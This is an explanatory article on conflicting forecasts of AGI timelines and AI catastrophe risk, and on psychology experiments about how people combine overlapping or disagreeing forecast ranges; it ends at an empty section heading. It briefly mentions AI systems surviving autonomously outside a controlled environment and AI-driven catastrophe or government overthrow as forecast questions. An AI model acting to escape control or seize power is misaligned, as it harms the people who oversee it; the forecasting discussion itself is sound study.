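# How governments and the public receive conflicting forecasts of AI progress and risk

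## The competing forecasts and the terms used to describe them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of how likely they are to cause some harm. AI companies, research groups, academics and professional forecasters publish them. The forecasts differ by decades on the dates and, for the worst outcomes, by a factor of more than a hundred on the probability. Governments plan with their own projections of growth, employment and tax revenue, which often take little account of what AI forecasters expect. Citizens and officials who hear several of these forecasts have to decide which to believe and whether to act on them.

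Many forecasts give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters' definitions vary. Others give dates for transformative AI, which would change the economy or society on a very large scale, for example by automating most jobs.

### Ranges, imprecision and conflict

A forecast range is a lower and an upper value between which a forecaster expects the outcome to fall. Suppose two economists estimate what share of today's office work AI will do in 2035. If one of them answers "10 to 40%", the width of her range shows her imprecision, the uncertainty within one forecast. If one answers 10% and the other 40%, each sounds precise, and the uncertainty comes from conflict, which is disagreement between forecasts of the same quantity. When both economists give ranges, imprecision and conflict can combine in four ways:

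| Relation | First forecast | Second forecast | Values inside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 10–40% | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Intersecting | 10–30% | 20–40% | 20–30% |
| Tangent | 10–25% | 25–40% | 25% only |
| Disjoint | 10–20% | 30–40% | none |

All six examples range from 10% to 40%. A reader who looked only at the lowest and highest values would treat them alike, and psychologists have tested in experiments whether people do this.

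Expert forecasts of AI vary both because individual experts are uncertain and because experts disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Each source accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

An official projection is a forecast that a public body issues for use in budgets, plans or policy. Its baseline is the single central path that the government uses to estimate what its policies will cost. If a finance ministry's baseline has productivity growing by 1.5% a year and an outside economist expects AI to raise growth to 3 to 5%, the two forecasts conflict.

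A scenario describes a possible future, usually without giving its probability. If a ministry publishes a scenario in which AI does 40% of office work by 2035, it is not predicting that AI will do that much. Readers easily miss the difference. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a very fast path to superhuman AI. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo no longer thought 2027 was the even-odds year by the time the scenario was being written, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

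Reception means how a forecast changes its audience's beliefs, worry, actions, trust in the source or support for policies. One of these can change without the others. For example, a minister who hears the 3 to 5% forecast may raise her private estimate from 1.5 to 2% but leave the budget unchanged. Her response may depend heavily on source credibility, meaning how competent and honest she thinks the economist is.

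### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest prominent forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panel members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for their exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

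Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had much earlier dates. Its list of AGI questions in late July 2026 showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version.

Company leaders have gone further. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, he said it would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts were for much slower progress.

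The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo put his median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

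Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes that view as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

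### Where the conflict is only apparent

Many of these dates are forecasts of different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI in software engineering. A company could have an automated coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI could arrive in 2050, in which case both medians would be right. A third event is the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

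A change of wording can shift the forecast date by decades, even within a single survey. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports two results from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

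At the other extreme, some people think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and 22.3% said that it does. Cybernews had asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's definition as both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

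Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to judge it right or wrong a year later. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 presents a similar difficulty. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had to write a precise version of the claim before giving that version a chance of around 6%.

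The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The panel's forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so without that assumption the chance reaches 50% later, between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, since medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and announced that from then on they would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The November dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed a pause and the predicted events did not happen in 2027, that would not prove the forecast wrong. An official who wants to know what will actually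 happen has to add her own estimate of the chance of a pause.

The panel answered about six months before METR published, so some of the gap between 2050 and 2027 may come from evidence the panel had not seen.

Quoting single years makes the remaining gap between the forecasts look wider than it is. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Ord's essay for Forethought describes the distribution around that median. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. That range overlaps with the panel's middle 50%, which runs from 2039 to 2065, even though the medians are twenty years apart. The comparison is loose because the definitions and confidence levels differ. Ord concludes that "no idea when it will happen" undersells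 such a distribution but describes it better than "4 years" does.

### Where forecasters really disagree

Forecasts can conflict even when they concern the same event under the same conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but in April their medians were two years apart. They had put different values into the model. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that, beyond that, the biggest difference was probably one of "vibes". By his account, Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding agents was leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt that progress was slower.

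More fundamentally, forecasters disagree about what counts as evidence. Much of the data on AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests that a computer can mark. Two people who expect the same benchmark scores may still predict dates for AGI that are decades apart, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

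The reaction to METR's November report followed the same pattern. Lifland and his co-authors called it the biggest influence on their new dates. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the estimate, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI released richer data on its own research in the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the AI Futures update but not its size, and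 puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing between them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Experts in the panel's own survey are on course to underestimate it too. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. These are short-run results, largely on benchmarks, and a reader who shares Naam's doubts will not take them as a guide to the date of AGI.

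### Forecasts of catastrophe

The sharpest recorded conflict between forecasts of AI risk comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the 22 participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

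The two groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small movement, since many participants did not attribute their changes to its arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

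Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds most, and most of these would resolve by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could survive on their own outside a controlled environment. By the participants' own numbers, the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

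The answer to one question seldom changes a forecast much. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If that result fails to appear, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The more likely outcome therefore moves her estimate by less than five points.

The groups remained divided because they reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Evidence that comes in before 2030 bears only weakly on either starting point. The project involved 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how experts in general divide, but it does show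 that time, goodwill and understanding were not enough to produce agreement.

Part of this conflict also depended on the question asked. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being along with extinction, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Some sceptics added that a 1% risk was already high, and one participant thought a 1% chance of mass death called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

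Later surveys, with different and larger groups, have found more agreement on lesser harms and on the importance of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The threshold for such an event is well below existential catastrophe. The Institute also asked the same people twice, about nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The scale measures importance, not danger, so it cannot show whether the two sides of 2023 would now be closer on extinction.

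## Experiments on forecast ranges that overlap or disagree

Someone who reads two forecast ranges for the same quantity may want a single range to plan with, and the several ways to get one can give very different answers. Psychologists have studied what people do with such pairs, using forecasts of temperature, exchange rates, sea level, snowfall and property damage. None of these experiments used forecasts about AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

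### Three ways to combine two ranges

Suppose one forecaster expects a value between 1 and 3 and another expects it to be between 5 and 7. The simplest way to combine the two ranges is to average their endpoints. The lower endpoints, 1 and 5, average 3, and the upper endpoints, 3 and 7, average 5, so the combined range is 3 to 5, where neither forecaster expects the value to fall.

A more cautious reader can take the outer envelope, which runs from the lowest value in either range to the highest, here 1 to 7. The envelope includes both ranges in full, but it also covers the gap between them and doesn't show which values are more likely.

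The remaining rule, which statisticians call a linear pool, is to average the probability distributions. The reader treats every value inside a forecaster's range as equally likely and then averages the two forecasters' probabilities. In this example, the result is a 50% chance that the value lies between 1 and 3, a 50% chance that it lies between 5 and 7, and no chance that it lies in the gap.

The rules give the results below for four pairs. The last column is the middle 80% of the averaged distribution, which leaves a 10% chance on each side.

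| Pair of ranges | Averaged endpoints | Outer envelope | Averaged distributions, middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 and 2–6 (identical) | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2.4–5.6 |
| 1–7 and 3–5 (nested) | 2–6 | 1–7 | 2.2–5.8 |
| 1–5 and 3–7 (intersecting) | 2–6 | 1–7 | 1.8–6.2 |
| 1–3 and 5–7 (disjoint) | 3–5 | 1–7 | 1.4–6.6 |

The psychologist Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, uses examples like these to show how much a rule for combining forecasts can obscure how forecasters' ranges differ. Averaging the endpoints gives 2–6 for the first three pairs, although the forecasters agree completely in only one of them. The envelope separates the identical pair from the rest but treats nested and intersecting ranges alike. Only averaging the distributions distinguishes nested from intersecting ranges, giving a two-in-three chance of a value between 3 and 5 for the nested pair and a one-in-two chance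 for the intersecting pair.

Averaging distributions in this way depends on the assumption that all values in a range are equally likely, which makes the midpoint the best single estimate. That assumption doesn't always hold. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, gives the example of a bookmaker who believes an event has probability P and wants a profit margin w. Her lower probability is (1 − w)P, and her upper probability is w higher. A reader who knows this can recover P by dividing the lower probability by one minus the width of the range. For a range of 0.3 to 0.6, P is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For 0.2 to 0.7, P is 0.4, although both ranges have a midpoint of 0.45.

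Most people seem to use the midpoint of a range as their best estimate. Smithson reanalysed a study from 24 countries in which people read phrases such as "very likely" in sentences from climate reports, then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. The midpoint came within 0.05 of the best estimate 75% of the time, compared with 49% for the bookmaker's formula. These were single ranges that people had written themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would combine two experts' ranges.

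### Measuring imprecision and conflict

Smithson used separate measures of imprecision and conflict to test whether people distinguish between them. Both measures use variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean.

He measures imprecision, which he calls ambiguity (A), by taking the variance of the two endpoints of each forecaster's range and averaging the two variances. The range 1–5 has a midpoint of 3, and each endpoint is 2 away from it, so its variance is 4. The range 3–7 is just as wide, so its variance is also 4, and A for this pair is 4. In the nested pair, 1–7 has a variance of 9 and 3–5 has a variance of 1, so A is 5.

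There are two plausible ways to measure conflict between two forecast ranges. C1 is the variance between their midpoints. C2 is the average of the variance between their lower endpoints and the variance between their upper endpoints.

| Pair of ranges | Ambiguity (A) | Conflict between midpoints (C1) | Conflict between endpoints (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 3–7 (intersecting) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–7 and 3–5 (nested) | 5 | 0 | 1 |

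The midpoints of the intersecting pair are 3 and 5, each 1 away from their mean of 4, so C1 is 1. Both midpoints of the nested pair are 4, so C1 is 0. C2 is 1 for both pairs, because both have lower endpoints of 1 and 3 and upper endpoints of 5 and 7.

The two measures define disagreement differently. Suppose one economist says that AI will do 10 to 40% of today's office work in 2035 and another says 20 to 30%. Both ranges centre on 25%, so under C1 the economists do not conflict at all, and one is just less sure than the other. They do conflict under C2, because the first treats 12% and 38% as plausible and the second rules them out.

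Smithson then modelled a reader's overall uncertainty as a weighted sum, θA + αC, where the weights θ and α lie between 0 and 1 and represent how much the reader minds imprecision and conflict, respectively. He built one model with C1, one with C2, and two that replace variance with the distances between endpoints. A fifth model adapts a theory by the economists Gajdos and Vergnaud. In it, a reader who cares little about imprecision mentally shrinks each range towards its midpoint, and a reader who cares little about conflict pulls the two forecasters' endpoints together.

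### Do nested ranges disagree?

Smithson tested the models online. He recruited 508 North American adults and kept the 395 whose answers he considered trustworthy. In each of four comparisons, participants saw two pairs of expert forecasts, both in words and as a graph. They chose which pair showed more agreement, which was vaguer and which made them more uncertain. Some participants read that the forecasts were about global temperature, and others that they were about the value of the Australian dollar. The topic made no significant difference, which is mildly encouraging for applying the results to AI.

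| Choice offered | Saw the second pair as more conflicting | Felt more uncertain about the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Identical ranges, or two different precise values | 84.3% | 60.0% |
| Identical ranges, or nested ranges that are narrower on average | 83.8% | 58.0% |
| Identical ranges, or nested ranges of the same average width | 87.6% | 76.7% |
| Intersecting ranges, or nested ranges with the same endpoints | 61.5% | 55.2% |

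Large majorities thought that nested ranges conflict more than identical ones, even when their midpoints were the same. This is strong evidence against C1, and Smithson concluded in his 2015 article that researchers could abandon models of that type.

In the last comparison, the intersecting pair should look more conflicting under C1, and the two pairs should look equally conflicting under C2. Instead, 61.5% of participants thought the nested pair conflicted more, so none of the five models passed every test. Smithson suggests that people treat a difference in width as a further disagreement. Experts who give ranges of 1–5 and 3–7 differ about the endpoints but are equally vague, while experts who give 1–7 and 3–5 also differ about how much anyone can know. When he added a penalty for unequal widths, the models fitted the choices better and passed the last comparison. But he made this change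 after seeing the data, so it still needed testing on new participants.

Judgments of conflict and vagueness each helped predict which pair made people more uncertain, and vagueness had almost twice the effect. But the two judgments were not fully independent, because participants who thought a pair agreed less also tended to call it vaguer. In the third comparison, 78% called the nested pair vaguer, although its ranges were no wider on average.

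Smithson warns against generalising from such bare examples. He had seen a bank's stakeholders decide that nested estimates should not count as disagreement. Readers who know that one expert had more data than the other may attribute the narrower range to the extra data and see no disagreement.

### Forecasts of sea-level rise

In two experiments published in 2018, researchers at Fordham University studied both what people conclude from a pair of forecasts and how they rate the pair. Participants read about ports in southern California that might need raising, and saw two scientists' forecasts of how far the sea would rise there over 50 years.

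In the first experiment, 130 students each saw three sets of forecasts in random order. In the conflicting set, one scientist predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In the imprecise set, both predicted 10 to 40 inches. In the mixed set, one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40, so the ranges met at 25. All three sets had an average of 25 inches, a low of 10 and a high of 40.

After each set, the students gave their best estimate and a range of likely values, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They also bet $10 on their estimate and could bid for insurance against losing. The researchers calculated the winning value from the experts' forecasts, so a student who thought both experts were wrong could not profit from that belief.

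| Forecasts shown | Best estimate (inches) | Width of the student's own range (inches) | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise: 10–40 and 10–40 | 25.9 | 23.3 | 4.28 |
| Conflicting: 10 and 40 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 3.78 |
| Mixed: 10–25 and 25–40 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 3.98 |

The best estimates barely differed, since students generally settled near the middle. In every case, their own ranges were narrower on average than the 30 inches the forecasts covered, and they were narrowest for the mixed set. The two ranges in that set meet at 25 inches, and students may have focused on that shared value instead of the extremes. Someone who reads two cautious experts' forecasts can therefore end up with a narrower view of the future than either the individual forecasts or their combined range would justify.

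Confidence, by contrast, was highest when the experts agreed on a wide range and lowest when they gave conflicting precise values. The bids for insurance showed the same pattern. The students also rated the sets on eight qualities, including credibility, completeness and likely accuracy. The imprecise set scored highest, the conflicting set lowest and the mixed set in between on every quality except precision, on which the sets did not differ. Experts who honestly disagree about a hard question may therefore lose credibility if they give falsely precise forecasts.

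Some students read that both forecasts came from the same climate model, and others that they came from two. This made no apparent difference to the students' estimates, confidence or ratings. Two forecasts from one model share its errors, so a careful reader would give their agreement less weight. Readers of AI forecasts could easily overlook this too, since Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, produce their separate dates with the same model.

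### Overlap and balance

The second experiment tested 30 mixed sets, many more than the first. All ran from 10 to 40 inches, but they varied in how the two ranges overlapped and in whether they were balanced around the centre. Each participant saw one of these mixed sets, along with the conflicting set and the imprecise set. After removing careless responses, the researchers analysed answers from 937 people, most of them from a national online panel.

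The ratings depended most on whether the experts' ranges overlapped. People rated intersecting and nested ranges much like two identical ranges. They rated disjoint ranges and tangent ranges, which share only an endpoint, much like two conflicting values. When the researchers mapped the sets by how similarly people had rated them, tangent sets appeared the most conflicting, even more than disjoint ones.

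People's best estimates depended most on whether the set of forecasts was balanced. A set is unbalanced when one range is narrow and sits towards one end, as with 10–35 and 35–40. When the narrow range was at the high end, best estimates averaged 4.8 inches below the mean of the forecasts, compared with 1.4 inches below for balanced sets and 1.3 inches below when the narrow range was at the low end.

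The researchers offer several explanations for why people lean towards low values. People may expect things to stay roughly as they are, they may suspect that experts with high forecasts are alarmists, or they may reasonably believe that a smaller rise is more likely. The researchers also suggest that people give more weight to an expert with a narrower range, but this fits the result poorly, because a narrow range at the high end should then have pulled estimates up.

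Some effects from the first experiment were weaker in this larger sample. Average confidence was 4.39 for the imprecise set and 4.23 for both of the others, and differences in insurance purchases were no longer significant. The results for ratings replicated better, but participants saw all three sets on screen together when rating them. That makes contrasts easier to see than they would be for someone who reads forecasts months apart.

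These results partly contradict Smithson's. His participants mostly saw nested ranges as conflicting, while the Fordham participants rated them close to full agreement. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Smithson made people choose between two pairs, and someone who sees only slight disagreement in the nested pair will still choose it over an identical pair. The 84% majority is evidence that most people see some difference, but it doesn't measure how large that difference is. On a rating scale, the same people could place nested ranges slightly below full agreement.

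This does not explain why Smithson's participants saw nested ranges as more conflicting than intersecting ones, while participants at Fordham overall rated nested ranges closest to agreement. Smithson's nested ranges shared a midpoint, and participants compared them directly with intersecting ranges that had the same endpoints. At Fordham, each person saw only one mixed set, and many of the nested sets were unbalanced. Direct comparison may draw attention to the difference in width. Only 61.5% of Smithson's participants chose the nested pair as more conflicting, so it is best to treat the question of which arrangement conveys more conflict as unsettled.

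Benjamin's 2015 dissertation from the same research programme, *The coupled impact of conflict and imprecision from multiple forecasts*, extended the design to three ranges. Overlap again mattered more for ratings and balance more for estimates, but participants sometimes rated intersecting sets of ranges as conflicting and disjoint sets as agreeing. Readers usually see more than two AI forecasts, so a rule based on pairs may be of limited use to them.

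### Do people prefer vague experts to conflicting ones?

Several experiments have found that people prefer experts who share a vague view to experts who contradict each other. Psychologists call this conflict aversion. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 adults to imagine running an art gallery that had hired pairs of experts to detect forgeries. One pair might agree that 8 to 12 of 20 works were genuine, while in another pair one expert might say 8 and the other 12. When participants read summaries like these, 65% preferred to rehire the vague pair rather than the conflicting pair. When they saw each expert's verdict on every work, the share fell to 57%. More than 80% of choices favored a clear consensus over either kind of uncertainty.

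The dislike of conflict seems to be more than a general dislike of uncertainty. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* reports an experiment in which the 30 participants, on average, avoided conflict but were drawn to ambiguity. Their attitudes to one did not significantly predict their attitudes to the other, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate link.

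The preference is less evident among professionals. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 employees of American insurers, most of them actuaries, to price cover for fire, flood and hurricane damage. A damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two risk-modelling firms had estimated the annual probability of damage. They either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one firm confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%.

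| Average annual premium, one-year contract | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Both kinds of uncertainty raised premiums, by 25% for an agreed range and 30% for a disagreement. Some of this increase may come from averaging the two estimates. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would charge 25% more than at 1%, even if indifferent to uncertainty. The researchers tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125, when a 1.25% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $1,250. With the corrected figure, the average margin above the expected loss is about $857 for an agreed range and $823 for a disagreement,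 against $632 when both firms say 1%. The insurers still seem to have charged extra for uncertainty, but less than the full 25% or 30%.

The average probability is the same in the agreed range and the disagreement, so comparing them avoids this problem. The overall difference of 4.5% was not statistically significant. Insurers charged more for disagreement about floods and hurricanes, but those differences were not significant either. The only significant difference was for fire, where insurers charged 8.3% less when the firms disagreed. These data therefore give little support to the idea that insurers charge more for conflict than for imprecision.

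When the two firms agreed on 1% for fire, all the insurers considered both firms competent, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, 66% considered both competent when the firms agreed and 69% when they disagreed, so disagreement did not lower the insurers' opinion of them. Asked whether anything about the estimates was unusual, 72% said yes when the firms disagreed about fire. For hurricanes, most insurers found the precise agreement on 1% unusual.

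Cabantous and colleagues attribute this to the available data. Insurers have long records of house fires, so two competent firms ought to reach the same figure. Hurricane estimates depend on climate models and on assumptions that experts can reasonably dispute. AGI has never arrived, so there are no past cases that could settle its date. An official who understands this may not hold disagreement against AI forecasters, and may even distrust them if they all give the same year. An official who thinks forecasting AI is like estimating fire risk could take the same disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

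### Two snow forecasts at once

People in these studies judged forecasts without learning what happened next. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) asked 349 students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. On each of 24 occasions, a student saw two providers' snow forecasts for the next day, made a decision and then learned how much snow fell. The forecasts were single values, not ranges. In the trials that the researchers analysed, the two forecasts either matched or differed by two inches, with one above the six-inch threshold for closing and the other below it.

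The students started with 120 points. They lost 2 points if they closed a school, and 6 if they left it open and at least six inches of snow fell. Closing was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of that much snow was above one in three. Students who gave equal weight to one forecast above six inches and one below should have closed the school.

Disagreement between forecasts reduced trust less than expected. Before the outcome, students rated their trust in a forecast at 3.11 out of 6 when the other provider agreed and 2.95 when it did not. Confidence in their own decisions fell further, from 3.27 to 2.93. Once they knew how much snow had fallen, accuracy affected trust far more than agreement did. Trust averaged 3.51 for accurate forecasts and 2.40 for inaccurate ones, and disagreement had no significant overall effect. When a forecast turned out to be wrong, students trusted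 it slightly more if the other provider had disagreed, probably because they already expected some error. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, had earlier compared the same two effects in revisions by a single source and also found that error reduced trust more than inconsistency did.

The students also made good use of disagreement between the forecasts. Their estimates stayed close to the average of the two, with slightly more weight on the higher one. They expected a wider spread of outcomes than when the forecasts agreed (3.2 inches instead of 2.7) and closed schools more often (63% of the time instead of 57%). If the providers had privately agreed to publish the same number, they would have hidden a useful warning.

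### Applying the results to two AI timelines

Two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, disagree about when AI will do 40% of today's office work. Ada expects it between 2028 and 2032, and Ben between 2036 and 2060. An official who averages the endpoints gets a range of 2032 to 2046, and will see no chance of this happening before 2032. If she averages the probability distributions instead, she gets a 50% chance that it will have happened by 2032. If she takes the full span of both forecasts, 2028 to 2060, she learns only that almost any date in the next few decades is possible. Her choice of rule could easily determine whether she starts retraining programmes now.

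The experiments suggest that without a rule, she would probably see the ranges as conflicting, because they don't overlap, and find them less credible than two wide ranges that agreed. Her best estimate might well fall near 2039, the average of the two midpoints, which Ada considers far too late. Her own range of possible dates would probably be narrower than 2028 to 2060.

Suppose Ada was less sure than she sounded, and when pressed gives her range as 2028 to 2045. The ranges now overlap, and going by the sea-level ratings, the official would see much more agreement. The ranges around Kokotajlo's and the expert panel's medians overlap too. If the laboratory results carry over, a newspaper that printed those ranges instead of the medians would give its readers a more accurate impression, one of less conflict. This doesn't justify widening ranges just to make forecasts appear to agree, since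 a range that doesn't reflect what the forecaster believes also misleads people.

It's much harder to say which way the official would lean. In the sea-level experiments people leaned towards lower numbers, but a lower number there also meant a milder outcome. With AI dates, the lower number is the earlier date, which is the more disruptive prospect. If people lean towards lower numbers, they will favour Ada's earlier date, but if they lean towards whatever disturbs the status quo least, they will favour Ben's later one. In the snow experiment, students leaned towards the forecast that would be worse to ignore, and an official who fears being caught unprepared might do the same.

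Other differences limit how far these predictions apply. The sea-level forecasts came from anonymous scientists, and participants' politics and beliefs about climate change made no difference to their answers. AI forecasts come from company heads, academics and campaigners whose names, records and possible motives readers may know. Participants could also assume that both scientists were predicting the same thing, at the same place and over the same 50 years, but readers of AI forecasts can't because the forecasts use different definitions and confidence levels.

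The feedback also differs. A student in the snow experiment learned the outcome within moments and could adjust her trust 24 times. An official who hears today that AGI will arrive in 2050 won't learn the outcome for many years, although she can check the same forecaster's short-run predictions. For most of that time she is like the students before they learned the outcome, when disagreement did reduce both trust and confidence.

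The sea-level ranges also all fell between 10 and 40 inches, while some AI forecasts have no upper limit. The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AGI will not exist before 2100. Nobody can average an endpoint of "never" with 2045, and an outer envelope that includes "never" has no end. Averaging the distributions still works, but only if forecasters publish the probability that the event never happens along with their dates.

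Forecasts of catastrophe raise a similar difficulty because they are so far apart. The final medians in the 2023 debate over existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of more than 160. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%, so the choice of average changes the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe more than sixfold. The choice mattered little for the insurers, whose two firms gave estimates that differed by a factor of four. Cabantous and colleagues used the geometric mean to set the 1% that their firms agreed on, and the ordinary average was 1.25%.

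## Experiments on source credibility and wording

Most participants in the experiments on ranges knew nothing about the experts except their forecasts. People in that position can use the forecast to judge the forecaster. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a text message asking for money. The recipient may worry about the sender if it comes from a relative, but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. An official who hears an alarming forecast about AI from a person she barely knows must make the same kind of judgment.

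### How a surprising forecast changes belief and trust

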